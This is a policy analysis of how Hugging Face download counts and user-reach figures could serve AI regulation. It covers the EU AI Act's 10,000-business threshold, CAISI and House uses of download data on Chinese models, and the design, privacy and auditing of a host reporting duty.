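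Open-weight models fit the user criteria badly because people can use them without registering with the developer. The Commission could count the Hub's account holders instead, since a public model is available to all of them. Hugging Face reported 13 million users for 2025, so the Hub would pass the threshold if as few as one user in 1,300 were an EU business. Every general-purpose model on the Hub would then be presumed to have a high impact from the day it was uploaded, even if nobody ever downloaded it. The rule makes more sense if it counts businesses registered to use a particular model, but most open-weight models have no such register.

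### Counting people where they use a model

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of how to measure reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). In it, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes somebody who types a question into a chatbot, but not somebody who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Röttger and colleagues argue that without this limit, nearly every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

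For example, at Airbnb, which uses Qwen, guests and hosts who write to the AI assistant would count. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb also uses a customised model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Customers whose calls the model summarises would probably not count, although a bad summary could affect how Airbnb treats them.

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A model that slightly favours one political position may have little effect on any single user, but it could shift public debate if millions of people consult it. They consider such harms less severe than those a highly capable model might cause, but almost certain to be happening already. These harms don't require an advanced model or users with bad intentions.

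Their proposal puts the reporting duty on whoever makes a model available to users, which may be a hosting company or an employer instead of the developer. Each month, these organisations would report three numbers for every general-purpose model they offer:

- registered users of a website or app who sent the model more than N requests;
- internet addresses that did so without registering;
- customers who did so through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model.

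The regulator would add up the reports for each model. N should be greater than one, so that a person who tries a model once doesn't count.

Suppose a hosting company has 3,000 API customers for an open-weight model, and one of them runs a chatbot with 2 million users. The hosting company's report alone would show a reach of 3,000. Adding the chatbot operator's report brings the total to 2,003,000, which counts the operator once too often but is much closer to the actual reach. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall. It could be larger for a popular open-weight model, because one person may use the same model through several unrelated apps.

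This approach covers open-weight models without relying on downloads. A company that runs Qwen for a million customers would report a million users, even if it had downloaded the model only once. The proposal leaves out people who run a model only for themselves, because Röttger and colleagues doubt there are enough such people to affect a threshold likely to be in the millions.

Hugging Face downloads have been considered as a substitute for monthly counts of EU users and rejected. A regulator needs to know how many people in the EU use a model each month, including when that number falls back below the regulatory threshold, and download counts can't show this.

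The proposal has its own gaps. Röttger and colleagues expect it to require reports from hundreds of organisations, but nobody has a list of them. A company that runs an open-weight model privately might not report, and the regulator might never notice. Download records could help if Hugging Face told the regulator which company accounts had downloaded a model. The law may also need to change, because the Act defines a provider as the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A hosting company that offers somebody else's model may not meet that definition. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the reporting they propose.

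### From worldwide downloads to EU business users

A regulator might still try to estimate business users from a download count. If D is the number of downloads, u the number of different users per download, e the share of users in the EU, b the share acting for a business, and k the average number of users per business, then the number of EU businesses is

B = D × u × e × b / k.

Qwen3.5-4B had about 18 million all-time downloads in mid-June 2026. The other inputs below are guesses.

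| Step | Low guess | High guess | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads worldwide | 18 million | 18 million | Anyone |
| Different users | 1 per 1,000 downloads: 18,000 | 1 per 10 downloads: 1.8 million | Hugging Face |
| Users in the EU | 10%: 1,800 | 25%: 450,000 | Hugging Face |
| Users acting for a business | 10%: 180 | 50%: 225,000 | Nobody, apart from some company accounts |
| Separate businesses | 5 users each: 36 | 1 user each: 225,000 | Nobody |

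The estimate ranges from 36 to 225,000 businesses, so it can't show whether the model passes 10,000. Outsiders have no data from the second row onward, and that row adds the most uncertainty.

Hugging Face could estimate the second and third rows from its request log. Suppose it found 180,000 different users, 15 per cent of them (27,000) in the EU. Using the same guesses for the last two rows, between 540 and 13,500 businesses would have downloaded the model, so the answer would still be uncertain. Hugging Face could narrow the range further by asking a random sample of logged-in users whether they had downloaded the model for work.

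Even a perfect answer would count only businesses that downloaded this copy from the Hub. It would miss those that used a repackager's version or paid a hosting company to run the model. For a very large model, the hosting companies' customer lists would probably be a better place to start, because few businesses can run such a model themselves.

### The rule since 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July, according to a guide to the changes also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concern deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, data for detecting bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. None of these alters the reach criterion, so the 10,000-user presumption appears to remain in place.

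There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model because of its reach. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

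The AI Office could use similar requests to investigate a model's reach. For example, it could ask Alibaba to buy the request log for its own repositories and report the number of different users in the EU. The Office would need a legal basis to ask Hugging Face directly for data on repackagers' copies.

### Downloads in American evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has used download counts to assess Chinese models. The government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study the adoption of foreign AI systems as well as their capabilities.

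In September 2025 CAISI evaluated three models from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. It used this figure to argue that the release of DeepSeek-R1 had increased the adoption of Chinese models "across the AI ecosystem".

A 1,000 per cent rise means the number became 11 times as large. NIST's announcement doesn't give the starting number or specify whether it compares monthly downloads or all-time totals. This matters because all-time totals grow even when interest is steady. If DeepSeek had 1 million downloads by January and then gained 1.25 million every month, its total would reach 11 million in eight months. That would be a 1,000 per cent rise even though monthly downloads had never increased.

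The figure also covers only DeepSeek. To show that R1 had helped Chinese models in general, CAISI would need to compare downloads of Qwen and other Chinese models before and after R1's release, and allow for the Hub's overall growth.

CAISI also used query counts. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter within four weeks of release, about 25 per cent more than an American open-weight model had in its first month. Query counts are better evidence of use than download counts, because repeated test downloads don't add to them.

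The same NIST announcement described DeepSeek as behind American models in adoption. The two claims don't conflict, because DeepSeek could have been growing quickly and still have had fewer users. But a reader who saw only the 1,000 per cent growth figure could easily overestimate how many users DeepSeek had.

CAISI made a more careful comparison in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It evaluated the model that month and published the results in December. CAISI compared Hugging Face downloads one month after each model's release. Kimi K2 Thinking had 10 per cent as many as DeepSeek-R1 and less than 5 per cent as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking had not been widely adopted compared with other open-weight models.

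Comparing models at the same age avoids the problem that download totals grow over time. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is more informative than the one with gpt-oss, because gpt-oss includes a version small enough to run on a good laptop. People who wanted to use Kimi K2 Thinking mostly needed a hosting company, and those users would not appear in the download figures. The figures are therefore evidence of low interest in downloading the model, but weaker evidence of how many people used it.

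Another Moonshot model shows how misleading a low download count could be. According to Bot Mutiny, Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot base model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere could have downloaded the base model once and still served all of Cursor's users.

CAISI has since published at least one major evaluation without a section on adoption. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's general and cyber capabilities, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards. To run the tests, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and installed them on its own servers. The evaluation therefore probably added to the model's download count, which another analyst might read as evidence of adoption.

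### The House report's 41 per cent

Two House committee chairmen also used a download share in their November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen put Chinese models at 41 per cent of downloads on the leading model repository over the preceding year. The figure appears under their first finding, that companies across the American economy already use these models widely.

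The percentage doesn't support that finding well, because it appears to cover downloads worldwide. Chinese models could account for 41 per cent of global downloads but a much smaller or larger share of US downloads.

The 41 per cent figure may also be out of date. Hugging Face published it in spring 2026, for the year to February. In August, The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* quoted Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, using 41 per cent for "the past year" to argue that China was winning the AI race. The chairmen used it again in November. Either the share was the same in three different periods, or people kept repeating an old figure as if it described the most recent year. Published shares for China also vary from 17 to 44 per cent, depending on the counting method and the models included.

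The committees' own investigation produced much better evidence. DoorDash told them that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It said it had also authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 to run. These details distinguish trying a model from relying on it, which a download count can't do.

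DoorDash's answers are also relevant to the chairmen's main warning. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. DoorDash said replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. The comparison may therefore be right for some uses and exaggerated for many others.

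The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so these cases can't show how common the models are in the whole economy. To estimate the share of American companies that depend on Chinese models, an agency would need to ask a random sample of companies the questions DoorDash was asked. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* similarly finds that adoption is hard to measure and that no central source has complete information.

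National download shares are even weaker evidence of geopolitical power, and Longpre and colleagues warn against reading their shares that way. Most downloads bring a developer neither income nor usage data. A high share also does not show how dangerous a country's models are. The House foreword cites public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks, an attack that would have needed only one copy of the model.

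In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) notes that Qwen has over 100,000 derivatives on the Hub and argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. The number of derivatives supports the claim of wide adoption, since it shows that many people build on Qwen. To support the rest of the argument, Luong would need evidence that Alibaba or other Chinese companies learn from those derivatives and that the resulting improvements attract new users.

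### What a reporting duty would specify

Many of these weaknesses arise because Hugging Face designed its figures for a website, not for regulation. A government could instead require large model hosts to report figures designed for regulation.

Part of this debate goes back to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop. They proposed that governments collect information on how organisations integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They also wanted governments to connect this information so that they could trace evidence of harm to the kind of use that caused it.

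A host's records would cover only the start of that chain. They would be more useful if they included the hash of each weights file. If an incident report also included the hash of the model involved, an investigator could find the model on the Hub and see how widely that exact version had spread.

The duty itself could have seven parts.

| Part | What the host would report |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | Users who received a complete, usable copy of the weights |
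| Deduplication | Different users per day, per month and since release |
| Country | Monthly users in each country, with cloud servers listed separately |
| Automated traffic | Totals with and without requests from known test systems, scanners and mirrors |
| Revisions | The old figure, the new one, the date and the reason |
| Deleted models | The last totals, the file hashes and the date of removal, kept for five years |
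| Audit | The result of a yearly recount by an outside organisation |

**Counting complete copies.** Counting only downloads of model weights would exclude programs that only check config.json. Because software may fetch a large model in many pieces or resume an interrupted download the next day, the host could count a user once they had received at least 95 per cent of a usable version within a week. For a GGUF repository, one compressed file would be enough. The same definition would work for every library, and other hosts could adopt it without copying Hugging Face's system of query files.

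**Counting different users.** Adding up daily user counts would count returning users more than once, so the host needs a separate monthly count, which it can make without keeping a list of users. A standard method called HyperLogLog turns each user's identifier into a random-looking number and uses part of it to assign the user to one of m groups. For each group, it records only the longest run of zeros at the start of the remaining digits. Long runs are rare, so they indicate that many different users have appeared. A returning user produces the same number, so the record doesn't change.

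The typical error is 1.04/√m, where m is the number of groups, so 16,384 groups give an error of about 0.8 per cent. The host can combine 30 daily tables into a monthly one by keeping the largest value for each group, as long as it converts identifiers the same way all month.

**Locating users.** An internet address shows where a machine is, not who owns it, so a German company that runs its software in an American data centre would appear as an American user. Large cloud providers publish the addresses they use, so the host could list this traffic separately instead of assigning it to a country. A regulator would then know how much of the national total was uncertain.

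An auditor could check the published download figures by recounting a random sample from the roughly 44,000 repositories that receive nearly all downloads. If 300 recounts all matched the published figures, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of those repositories had errors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor should also test the log by making a known number of downloads from accounts in several countries. If 40 accounts downloaded a model 1,000 times, the host should report 40 users.

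### Privacy of people who download models

The strongest objection is that governments could use download records to watch people. People may download a model to study its political censorship, test an attack on it or discuss a medical problem in private. They may stop doing so if they think an official could find out.

Publishing totals instead of individual records removes most of this risk, but small numbers can still reveal something. Suppose a host hides Luxembourg's figure because it is below 100, but publishes the EU total of 12,400 users and exact figures for the other 26 countries, which add up to 12,397. Anyone can work out that Luxembourg has three users. Rounding every figure to the nearest hundred would prevent this.

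Coarse figures would be enough for research on market shares and for most national comparisons. Investigating a harmful model with 30 users would require more detail, since the public figure might be only "fewer than 100". A regulator could receive the exact number without learning who the users were.

Letting only the regulator see the download log doesn't solve the problem by itself, because officials can misuse a database and attackers can steal it. It would be safer to leave the log with the host and let the regulator send questions, such as how many users in France downloaded a particular file in May. The host could publish the number of questions it received each year, and the law could require a court order before anyone asked for users' identities.

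The agency in the insecure code example may want to contact users, but it doesn't need their names either. Hugging Face could send the warning to every account that had downloaded the model, provided it had kept the links between accounts and downloads. If it deleted those links after 90 days, it couldn't warn people who had downloaded the model in its first month, because nobody discovered the flaw until four months after release. Keeping them for a year would protect more users from bad models but expose more of them if the log leaked. A host could reduce this conflict by letting users choose whether to receive warnings and keeping the links only for those who opted in.

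### Small hosts and movement to other platforms

A university that shares a few models on its own website shouldn't have to build a reporting system. For organisations that run models, Röttger and colleagues propose a minimum number of users, set so that most organisations would know whether the rule covered them without much analysis. Governments could set a similar minimum for hosts. The Hub and a few rivals would probably account for most downloads, so a high minimum would lose little information about the market. Röttger and colleagues also suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the final thresholds, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed.

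A download minimum would give some developers a reason to move to smaller hosts. People who wanted to avoid attention could also share files directly. Collections can move easily between hosts. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

But Civitai had removed those models, while a reporting duty would only count them. A rounded monthly total would give most people who download a language model for work little reason to leave a convenient platform. The people most likely to leave would be those sharing abusive or illegal models. The duty would therefore work better for monitoring supply and warning ordinary users than for finding deliberate misuse, so a government should not make finding misuse its main justification.

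Foreign hosts would be harder to regulate. The AI Act already covers providers based outside the EU that place models on its market (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A reporting duty for hosts could follow the same principle and cover ModelScope's users in the EU, but it would be difficult to enforce against a company with no European office. If ModelScope refused to report, official figures would understate downloads of Chinese models, which are the ones many governments most want to follow.

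### Dependence on one company

CAISI, the House chairmen, Luong, and Longpre and colleagues agree that Chinese models have spread quickly, but all four used data from Hugging Face. Any fault in Hugging Face's counts could affect them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used independent data.

Four of the nine people who wrote the main study work for the company, which benefits when governments treat its platform as the centre of open AI. This doesn't mean they distorted the results, and their access let them remove repeated requests, which no outsider could have done. But a regulator shouldn't base a developer's duties on numbers the developer can't check or challenge.

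A legal duty would reduce this dependence because Hugging Face could no longer change or withdraw the figures as it liked. But the duty could also increase the dependence if lawmakers adopted the company's present counting rules and its rivals had to copy them. If the law instead defined the result to be reported, such as the number of users who received complete weights, each host could use its own system to measure it.

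Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face makes an outside audit more urgent, because Nvidia has its own models on the Hub. The auditor should therefore report to the regulator, choose the sample without telling the company, and include models from Nvidia and its main rivals every year.
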